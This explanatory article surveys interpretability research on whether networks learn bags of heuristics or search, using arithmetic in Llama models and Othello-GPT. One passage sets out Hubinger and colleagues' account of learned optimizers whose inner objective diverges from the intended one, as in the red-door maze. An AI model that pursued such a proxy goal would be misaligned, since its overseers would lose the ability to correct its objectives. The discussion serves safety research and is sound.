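# Bags of Heuristics in Trained Neural Networks, and Whether Heuristics Can Add Up to Search

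## Heuristics, algorithms and search: what the terms mean and how researchers test for them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's structure and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Nobody knows beforehand which method the trained network will use. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the field's task as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand.

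Researchers who look inside trained networks often find no tidy algorithm. In networks that do arithmetic, follow board games or find routes, they have found large collections of narrow rules, each right in some situations and wrong in others. Such a collection might only imitate planning on familiar problems. But if enough rules feed into one another, it might amount to a search through alternative courses of action. Training might produce that search gradually, with no identifiable point at which a search mechanism forms.

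### Inside a transformer

Many networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and board squares in some chess networks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers.

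These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the vector after the attention step has made its addition. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have written into it.

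The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to other positions and copies over a weighted mixture of their contents. In the prompt "226 − 68 =", for instance, a few heads carry the numbers and the minus sign to the last position, where the answer has to appear. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which becomes active to the degree that the residual stream matches a certain pattern, then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activity.

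After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every possible answer, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Adding d to one answer's logit multiplies the odds of that answer by e to the power d. This makes it easy for many weak contributions to add up to a confident output. For example, ten neurons that each add 0.3 to an answer's logit together multiply its odds by about 20, which raises its probability from 50 to about 95 per cent.

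### Heuristics, algorithms and search

A heuristic is a rule that applies to a limited pattern of inputs and favours certain answers, usually but not always correctly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in the language model Llama3-8B that activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, this favours the correct answer, 158, but also 157 and 171, so other neurons have to distinguish 158 from the rest of the range. In a bag of heuristics, many such rules each make a small contribution, in no particular order, and their sum determines the output.

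Here, an algorithm is a procedure with a short description that gives the right answer on every input of a given kind. For example, the instructions for column addition with carrying fit on a page and work for numbers of any length. A lookup table is the opposite extreme, since it only stores an answer for each question that came up in training. A bag of heuristics falls between the two. It can handle questions that never came up in training if the right rules happen to fire, but nothing guarantees that they will.

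Look-ahead and search both involve future steps. A chess player can favour a knight fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once, purely because of how it looks on the present board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this kind of heuristic with look-ahead, which means representing future steps along one line and using them to choose the present step. A player looks ahead when she follows one forced sequence in her head and plays its first move. Search also requires generating several candidate lines, comparing them by a criterion and choosing accordingly, as when she considers three sequences and picks the one that wins the most material.

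A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions based on their consequences, so its choices adapt when the goal or the obstacles change. It may rely on a world model, an internal representation of an environment's states and how actions change them. It may also contain a plan representation, internal activity that encodes future actions and, when edited, changes the system's behaviour.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Behaviour alone does not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not qualify because the search was done by the person who designed it. In a 2021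 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned alternatives such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system counts as having goals if ascribing them helps to predict its behaviour.

This definition matters to people who want to know whether a network has goals. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights for those that score well on a criterion the programmers chose. If the resulting network also searches, it uses a criterion of its own, which no programmer wrote down. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so that reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. An inspector could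 at least look for a searching network's criterion and perhaps correct it, but a bag of heuristics may have no single place where a goal is stored.

It is less clear how far researchers can rely on the definition. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent goals. They count humans as optimizers, though nobody has located an explicit objective function in a human brain. A simple reflex such as "walk to the nearest red thing" involves no search, yet it would also go wrong among the blue doors. Researchers also disagree about whether rules and search are different in kind or lie on a continuum.

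### One maze, three mechanisms

A six-square maze can show why these mechanisms are hard to tell apart. The lower row is A, B, C and the upper row is D, E, F, with D above A. A network has to move from a start to an exit, one square at a time. The training mazes differ in where they put the start, exit and inner walls, but each has a single shortest route, and every open step that reduces the distance to the exit (counting rows and columns and ignoring walls) lies on that route.

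One network might contain a lookup table with the correct next step for each square of each training maze. Another might always step to the open neighbouring square nearest to the exit. A third might search by extending every possible route from the present square one step at a time until one reaches the exit, then taking the first step of that route. All three make the same moves on the training mazes, so no score on those mazes can distinguish them.

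In a new maze, the start is at A and the exit is at C. Walls separate B from both C and E, so B is a dead end and the only route is A, D, E, F, C. The lookup table has no entry for this maze, so its output is arbitrary. The rule leads to B, because B is one square from the exit and D is three. The only open step from B is back to A, where the rule leads to B again, so the network moves back and forth between the two squares forever. Search drops the route through B after one step and moves up to D, away from the exit, because the successful route begins there.

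With two more rules, "do not enter a square with walls on three sides unless it is the exit" and "do not turn back", the bag of heuristics solves the new maze too. It still fails on a dead end two squares long, because the first of those squares has only two walls. More rules could cover that case as well. A big enough bag may match search on every maze a researcher happens to try, so success on a few new mazes is weak evidence of search.

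Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect search when the problems are varied. Let P be the total amount of optimization that training supplies, x the amount that the trained network performs for itself on each maze, and f(x) what training must spend to build that ability. If there are N mazes and each needs a completely different policy, the optimization that goes into each maze is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

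As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and x dominates, so building a searcher works better than tuning answers maze by maze. They call this a toy model, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that every maze needs its own policy. "Turn towards the exit" breaks that assumption because this one simple rule works in many mazes, and a network that has learned it gains from search only on the remaining mazes.

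### Reading and editing a network's activity

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity off a network's internal activity. To learn whether a maze network encodes the direction of the exit, they would run the network on many mazes, save the activity at one layer, train the probe to predict the direction from that activity, and test the probe on mazes left out of its training. A high score shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, because information in the residual stream may have no effect on later layers.

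A complex probe may also infer features that the network does not use, a warning that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) repeats from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema. The risk is acute when researchers probe for plans. The layout of a maze fully determines the best route, so a powerful probe with access to the layout could solve the maze itself and appear to have found a plan in the network. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes and compare them with baselines, such as the same probe on a network with random weights. Barez and colleagues describe another control, which subtracts the probe's accuracy on randomly labelled inputs from its accuracy on the real labels. A low score is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since the network may hold it in a form that the probe cannot detect.

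The logit lens passes a middle layer's activity through the network's output stage to show what the network would answer at that depth. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. When GPT-2 processed a text about GPT-3, the lens gave "oreceptor" as the continuation of "an aut" at an earlier depth and the correct "oregressive" at a later one. Researchers can also apply the lens to the vector that a single neuron writes, to list the answers that the neuron promotes. Nikankin and colleagues used it this way to interpret the arithmetic neurons they studied.

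The logit lens assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last one, and they may not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes a version with a learned correction for each layer. Even a good lens only decodes a prediction at each layer, without showing how the model computed it. A bag of heuristics would produce an answer that becomes clearer from layer to layer as the heuristics' effects add up, but an algorithm working in stages could produce the same pattern.

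Finding out what a network uses requires interference. Ablation means switching off a component, by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measuring what depends on it. Researchers call a set of components that together carry out a task a circuit, and Barez and colleagues give two scores for one:

- necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated ÷ normal performance)
- sufficiency = performance with everything else ablated ÷ normal performance

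Both need a comparison with random components of the same number, because damage anywhere can hurt a network.

Activation patching is a more selective test that replaces part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such methods to non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the first prompt and save its activity, run the second normally, and then run the second again with the saved activity swapped in at one layer and position. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the saved activity at that layer and position is enough to shift the answer. The choice of inputs determines what the test isolates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that swapping in activity from the Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would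 instead locate where the model stores the language, and that the result would not show what happens on prompts the researchers didn't try. For chess, Jenner and colleagues chose pairs of positions with one small difference that should affect look-ahead but have little effect on shallow heuristics.

Redundancy complicates these tests. If either of two components can produce the answer by itself, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when another head fails, and cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. A bag of heuristics is redundant almost by definition, since many rules favour the same answer, so researchers learn more by ablating whole groups of similar neurons than by ablating neurons one at a time.

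Researchers can repeat these measurements on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Comparing checkpoints shows whether a mechanism developed gradually or in a transition, a change of mechanism concentrated in a short stretch of training. A probe fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another because the network's internal representations change during training.

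### Results that would tell the mechanisms apart

Researchers look for reuse of one component across positions, because an algorithm applies the same step wherever it is needed, while a bag of heuristics may contain a separate rule for each place. In the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied, some attention heads follow the moves of a single piece type from any square on the board, which is more general than a rule about one square. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, but each layer has its own weights, so a step learned in one layer must be learned again to be used in another. Finding copies of a step in several layers is therefore not evidence against an algorithm.

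The dead-end maze illustrates out-of-distribution testing, which means testing a network on inputs unlike those in training. The pattern of errors is more informative than the error rate. Errors that cluster around a recognizable feature, such as dead ends longer than one square, suggest a missing rule. If errors increase steadily with the length of the route, the network may be doing a sound search but running out of layers.

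Search should also improve with extra computation, because more steps let it examine more candidates, whereas a lookup finishes at once. This is easiest to test on recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Researchers let the network run for extra rounds before it acts and check whether it then solves harder problems. They can't do this with an ordinary transformer, which has a fixed number of layers for each output. Improvement is not conclusive evidence of search, since local rules that correct one another's outputs could also work better with more rounds.

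Researchers can also edit a supposed plan and see how the network's behavior changes. If a probe finds a direction in the network's activity that stands for "go up at the next junction", they can add that direction to the residual stream, a technique called steering, and watch whether the network goes up. They can also edit the encoded position of the exit. If the whole route changed to suit, that would be evidence of goal-directedness. Barez and colleagues caution that such an edit may disturb several features at once or work through an unintended pathway, so a successful edit shows causal influence without explaining the mechanism. A network that follows an edited plan may have represented only that one plan, so to establish search, researchers would also have to find the candidates the network rejected and the criterion that ranked them.

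## Arithmetic in language models

Arithmetic is a good place to look for an algorithm inside a network because people already have one to compare with, column addition. Nikankin and colleagues looked inside four language models and found that the models relied on a few thousand neurons, most of which followed narrow rules about the numbers in the problem. They concluded that the models had neither learned an algorithm like column addition nor memorized individual sums.

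The four models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, all released between 2021 and 2024 and now far behind the best systems. Each prompt consisted of four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", and the model had to give the whole answer as its next token, without writing out intermediate steps. The two numbers ranged from 0 to 300, and division ignored remainders, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. Llama3-8B correctly answered 97 per cent of additions, 96 per cent of subtractions, 84 per cent of multiplications and 92 per cent of divisions. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J averaged only 43 and 37 per cent, and even these averages overstate their ability, because half of the division problems have the answer 0. The detailed findings come from Llama3-8B. The other models gave similar results, but for Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J these explain only the minority of problems that the models got right.

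### From the prompt to the answer

To find the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time, giving the model a problem such as 226 − 68 and swapping in activity from an unrelated one such as 21 + 17. If r is the answer to the original problem and r′ the answer to the unrelated one, the effect of the swap is

effect = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

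where P is a probability before the swap and P\* the same probability after it. The effect is large if the swap makes r′ much more likely or r much less likely. They averaged it over 100 problems for each operation, using only problems that the model answered correctly.

The first MLP layer adds numerical information to each number. One of its neurons is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. Three attention heads then each copy one part of the problem (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the last position. Addition, subtraction and division need three more heads, and multiplication needs 17 more. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, the MLP layers at the last position turn this information into an answer. A linear probe could read the correct answer accurately only at that position and from about layer 16 onwards.

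To check that they had found the right components, Nikankin and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to its average activity. They then computed

faithfulness = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(whole model) − N(nothing))

where N is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any answer, and "nothing" means that every component is at its average. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operations. This does not mean that it solves 96 per cent of the problems. N falls below 1 as soon as a wrong answer has the highest logit, so a score of 0.96 means that the correct answer usually stays at or near the top.

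Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons and found that about 200 in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough to keep faithfulness high. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operation, about 45 per cent of which were unique to it.

### What the neurons respond to

For each important neuron, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activity for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots had stripes or blocks that a person could recognize, and they sorted these into five types:

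- **Range.** The neuron responds when one of the numbers or the result lies in an interval. One neuron in the last layer responds to sums from about 240 to 270, and the answers it promotes most are 254, 255 and 253.
- **Remainder.** The neuron responds to a certain remainder on division. One subtraction neuron responds to results divisible by 8 and promotes 192, 384 and 288.
- **Digit pattern.** The neuron responds to certain digits in certain places, such as a second number that ends in 8.
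- **Identical numbers.** The neuron responds when the two numbers are equal. In subtraction, such a neuron promotes 0.
- **Several results.** The neuron promotes two to four unrelated answers. This type occurs only in division.

Some of these neurons respond to both numbers together and directly promote plausible results. Others respond to only one number and often write to the residual stream information that later layers use, rather than an answer.

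A program then matched neurons to rules. If a rule applied to k problems, the program took the k problems on which a neuron was most active and counted how many of them the rule covered. For neurons that promote results directly, it also considered how much the neuron promoted the correct answer. An overlap of at least 60 per cent counted as a match, and 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

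That figure depends on a list of rules that people drew up by looking at plots. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they may have imposed human categories on the model, and they could not find clear patterns in the neurons that matched no rule. The categories are also coarse. A neuron that responds to numbers from 105 to 205 is classified under a rule for 100 to 200. A neuron can also count as matching a rule while missing up to 40% of the problems the rule covers.

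### How weak rules add up

An example with invented logits shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose three rules fire on 226 − 68. The first adds 2.0 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, the second adds 1.5 to every number ending in 8, and the third adds 1.0 to every number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3.

| Candidate answer | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 on division by 3 | Sum |
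|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 168 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 155 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 128 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 157 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The correct answer, 158, has the highest sum. Only one number in 30 satisfies both the second and third rules, and only one of those also satisfies the first. So the bag picks out a single number even though each rule allows many.

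If all the numbers from 0 to 999 start with equal logits, these sums give 158 a probability of less than 4 per cent. With four neurons for each rule instead of one, every sum is four times as large and the probability rises to about 93 per cent.

### Switching off the rules

If the model works this way, switching off a rule should mainly reduce accuracy on the problems to which it applies. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 correctly answered problems that fitted each rule and 100 that did not, then set all the neurons that followed the rule to zero. Accuracy on the problems that fitted fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. For most rules, it fell less on the other problems.

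The drop was partial because some neurons don't fire on problems that fit their rule, and other rules still favour the correct answer. In the invented example, removing the third rule leaves 158 tied with 168 and 178, and any further rule that favours 158 over the other two would restore the answer.

In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues worked out which rules applied to each problem, given its numbers and correct answer, and switched off the neurons that matched those rules best. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons associated with rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every training checkpoint they examined.

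These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the neurons and that each one specializes in certain problems. They are weaker evidence that the rules work independently and in no particular order, because neither measured whether later neurons depend on earlier ones. Some dependence is likely, because the neurons that respond to a single number pass information to later layers.

To study why the model sometimes fails, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that it got right with 50 that it got wrong. The neurons' total push toward the correct answer was a little smaller on the problems that the model got wrong. Slightly more neurons applied to those problems on average, so the errors did not come from too few rules applying. In the invented example, if the "ends in 8" neuron fired at a fifth of its usual strength, the lead of 158 over 155 would shrink from 1.5 to 0.3, and a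 small push from an unrelated neuron could reverse it. This explanation of the errors is tentative because the difference was slight and the comparison covered only 100 problems.

### Numbers as circles

The list of rules doesn't explain how the model combines the last digits of 226 and 68, which it must do before a neuron can respond to a result ending in 8. Other researchers have looked for the explanation in how models represent numbers.

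Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that Fourier features were critical for addition in a version of GPT-2 with extra training on arithmetic, and gave preliminary evidence of similar features in larger models. A Fourier feature with period T represents a number a as the pair cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), which is the position of a clock hand that goes round once every T steps. A hand with period 10 shows the number's last digit, a hand with period 2 shows whether it is odd or even, and a hand with period 100 shows roughly how large a number below 100 is. Nikankin and colleagues replied that these features were only part of a more complex mechanism.

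Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, took the idea further in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used numbers from 0 to 99 and added instructions to the prompt, and under these easier conditions GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent of additions correctly and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent. They proposed that a model represents the number a as

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

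where C is a fixed matrix that turns the nine numbers in the brackets into a vector as long as the residual stream. The first entry grows steadily while the other eight go round in circles, so they call the shape a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, they gave it a problem with the wrong first number and then patched in the activity for the right one. Patching in the real activity raised the logit of the correct answer by 8.34. Patching in the helix, which uses only nine numbers, raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical compression to nine numbers and 3.09 for a polynomial. So the helix captures most of the information about a number that the model needs to add it. The helix did worse than the standard compression on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, which suggests that models also use other information about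 numbers.

A model with such a representation could add by turning the hands. For 36 + 59, the hand with period 10 stands at 6 for the first number and at 9 for the second. Turning it through both angles takes it to 15, the same position as 5. The hand with period 2 ends at "odd", and the hand with period 100 ends at 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

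They could not show how the model takes the central step. They suspect that it uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but could not isolate this calculation in the network. They also found that the helix for the sum had less influence on the output in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. So their evidence is strong for the way numbers go in and for the presence of a combined result, and much weaker for the procedure that connects them.

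*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting round a circle of twelve months. The addition takes place in layer 18, where the paper identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP neurons, which fall into separate groups for different periods. The model uses the same neurons for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

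They tested this by moving the sum between tasks. When they copied the part of the residual stream that represents the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying it from the August question into an addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. The model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but when they copied its internal sum into an addition problem, the output was often the correct 30. Across the month questions that the model answered wrongly, the copied sum produced the correct total in 63 per cent of trials, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

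This is the best evidence here of an algorithm-like component, because a rule that training had fitted only to written sums would not be expected to work on months. But Feucht and colleagues had to scale up the circles to ten times their normal size to change the model's answers by turning the hands directly. They take this as a sign that these features alone may not fully control the later layers. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same work by Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in it, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

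### Digits and parallel paths

The circle with period 10 represents the last digit separately from the rest of the number. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar separation across all the digits. Earlier researchers had used probes to read each decimal digit from a model's activity, even in models that take in 347 as a single token. Baeumel and colleagues searched for groups of neurons whose activity depended on the pair of digits in one place, such as the tens, and then swapped the activity of one group at a time between problems.

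The model was given 347 + 231, which is 578, but the activity of its units neurons was replaced with their activity on 261 + 512, which is 773. Its answer changed to 573, combining the last digit of 773 with the first two digits of 578. In Llama3-8B, such swaps produced the intended mixture in 51 per cent of additions for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In Llama3-70B, the figures were only 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent.

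Column addition also needs carrying, which these groups seem not to do. Baeumel and colleagues took the units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and put it into another sum. The model was then more likely to answer 572 than 582, using the new last digit without adding 1 to the tens. They conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carrying, but they did not find it.

Their addition groups were also very large, together containing an average of 60.3 per cent of a layer's MLP neurons in Llama3-8B, compared with the 1.5 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues needed. This is partly because the neurons were selected differently. Baeumel and colleagues chose neurons whose activity varied with the digits, whether or not they affected the answer, while Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the output.

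Anthropic found a coarser division in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Baeumel and colleagues summarize that work, one path estimates the size of the result while another produces its last digit. On 36 + 59, an estimate of 90 to 99 and a last digit of 5 leave only 95. Anthropic's 2025 paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also describes features that work like entries in a lookup table. One is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and it promotes outputs that end in 5.

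### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same activity at different levels. A neuron that fires when the hand with period 10 points at 8 also implements the rule "the result ends in 8". A rule for results from 150 to 180 is a rough estimate of size. In the invented example, one rule about size and two about remainders together identified 158, and Anthropic's two paths work the same way.

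Baeumel and colleagues looked for this connection in a small sample of the strongest neurons from each group. The hundreds group included a neuron for results from 900 to 999, and the units group included one for even results. They suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits, but call the evidence preliminary. It also doesn't cover all the heuristics. The subtraction neuron for results divisible by 8, for instance, fits neither a single digit nor any of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

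The accounts differ on whether one general operation or many separate rules produce the sum. For addition, the work on months favours a general operation, at least for small numbers. There is much less evidence of one for multiplication and division, which Baeumel and colleagues did not study and the helix explains less well, so a bag of heuristics remains the best available description of them. Even for addition, nobody has shown that these models have an algorithm in the strict sense, since they make mistakes on short sums and researchers have not yet explained how they carry digits.

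*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) extends the method of Nikankin and colleagues by testing three Llama 3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama-3-8B solved 96.9 per cent of multiplications in code, 75.4 per cent in symbols and 65.3 per cent in words. An algorithm that took only the two numbers as input would be equally accurate in all three forms, but the model may have trouble reading the question rather than multiplying.

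Naganna and colleagues found that all three formats share a core of important neurons. They then took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They infer that the formats use the same circuit in different states. But these neurons lie in the layers that produce the answer, so the copied activity may already have contained the correct answer.

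Their results also cast some doubt on the labels. When they classified the shared neurons separately in each of the three formats, only 30.6 per cent received exactly the same rule types every time. The figure was 53.9 per cent for addition and between 20 and 25 per cent for the other operations. The labels overlapped far more than chance would predict, so they are not arbitrary, but a neuron's label may describe how it behaves on one kind of prompt rather than a rule it always follows.

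The way a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read a number such as 226 as one token, and they warn that models that read single digits might work differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, how text is split into tokens determines whether Fourier features develop. Baeumel and colleagues examined Gemma 2 9B, which reads single digits. Because it writes an answer one digit at a time, it can leave most of the computation for later steps. Just before it wrote the hundreds digit of a sum, they found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller group for the tens that may check for a carry, and none for the units.

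## Legal moves in Othello

An arithmetic prompt gives the model everything it needs directly, but an Othello network given only the moves so far has to work out the current board before it can identify the legal moves.

Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal if the square is empty and the new disc traps an unbroken line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The line can run horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and the player flips every trapped disc to their own colour. For example, if part of a row reads empty, white, white, black, Black may play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. A player with no legal move must pass. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not the colour of each disc, because a disc can change colour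 many times after it is placed.

### A board inside the network

Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT in 2022. It is a transformer with eight layers (numbered 0 to 7) and about 25 million weights. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes its training data as 20 million artificial games in which both sides chose at random among the legal moves. Each token represents the square played in one move, and the network predicts the next token. The data don't include the rules, the colours of the pieces or a picture of the board. Because the moves are random, the best prediction gives equal probability to every legal move and zero to every other square.

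Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong, while probes that were small neural networks got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues traced the linear probes' errors to these labels. When they instead labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player to move, linear probes were more than 99 per cent accurate from the end of layer 4 onwards. The new labels suit the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

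The network also uses this board. Li and colleagues changed the network's activity so that the probe read one disc as the other colour, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board rather than the real one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by editing along the directions their linear probes found. Edits work better in several layers than in one, which *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) attributes to the layers building up the board gradually while also using it.

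Probe scores need a baseline because some of the board is easy to work out from the move list. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with move summaries that don't simulate flips. The most detailed summary shows the board as it would look if every disc kept its first colour, which is enough to identify the empty squares. Support for the claim that the network has a world model was strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

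*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. It reports that all seven learned the layout of the board and that their board features were very similar. The learned board is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network, but different networks could still compute it in different ways.

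### Rules that update the board

In 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager published an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, on how the network computes the state of the board and then chooses legal moves. Their best guess was that it uses many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm.

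Lin and colleagues found a fairly tidy mechanism for detecting whether a square is occupied. For each square outside the centre, one neuron in layer 0 activates when the latest move lands there. One attention head brings in the previous move, and another brings in the one before it. They suspected that other heads do the same for older moves, but did not check.

Working out who holds a square is harder. The rule traced in most detail belongs to L1N421 (neuron 421 in layer 1). If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". "Yours" means the player who has just moved, because the labels are from the viewpoint of the player who moves next. The four squares run in a straight line from A4, on the edge of the board, to D4, in the centre. The rule matches a common result of playing A4, in which the new disc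 and one on D4 trap the discs on B4 and C4.

This is a heuristic because the neuron checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not the colour of their discs. If the move at A4 was legal because of a different line, B4 or C4 may still belong to the other player, and the neuron then pushes the network towards the wrong colour. Lin and colleagues found that the network then took longer to work out the colours of these squares, but later layers eventually corrected the mistake.

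The check on B4 involves another neuron, L0N377, which inhibits L1N421 when B4 is empty. Three attention heads detect whether B4 is among the earlier moves. If it is, they inhibit L0N377, so L1N421 can fire. The rules are therefore not strictly independent, since one neuron's output can determine whether another fires.

Neuron L1N421 does not respond to the same arrangement of discs elsewhere on the board, whereas a general procedure for flipping discs would work anywhere. But Lin and colleagues traced only this rule in full. Their evidence for the other rules was less direct. From layer 0 to layer 4, the probe's answer for a square often switched back and forth, as would happen if the model were adding up the outputs of many fallible rules.

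### Neurons that detect legal moves

Once the network has a board, it has to find the legal moves. Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that detect patterns sufficient to make a move legal. In an example from Singh and colleagues, C0 is empty, D1 is "yours" and E2 is "mine", so the player to move can play C0 and flip D1. Each pattern combines a square to play, the direction of the line and the number of discs to flip, and the board has 1,036 such patterns.

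They treated each neuron as a detector that is either on or off and computed its F1-score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the neuron's activations in which one of its patterns was present, and recall is the share of positions with such a pattern in which the neuron was active. Over 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99, each for a group of patterns that make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2 per cent of the 1,036 patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6 per cent when Lin and colleagues included neurons that serve more than one move and lowered the threshold to 0.9. The total of 1,036 includes 76 patterns for the four centre squares, where nobody can ever play, so coverage of the usable patterns is probably higher.

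Unlike most of the arithmetic neurons, which favoured a whole range of answers, each of these detectors picks out a pattern that is enough on its own to make a move legal. Together, the patterns cover every way a move can be legal, so a complete set of perfect detectors, working from a correct board, would apply Othello's rule for legal moves case by case and never make a mistake. The word "heuristic" fits the neurons that update the board better than it fits these detectors.

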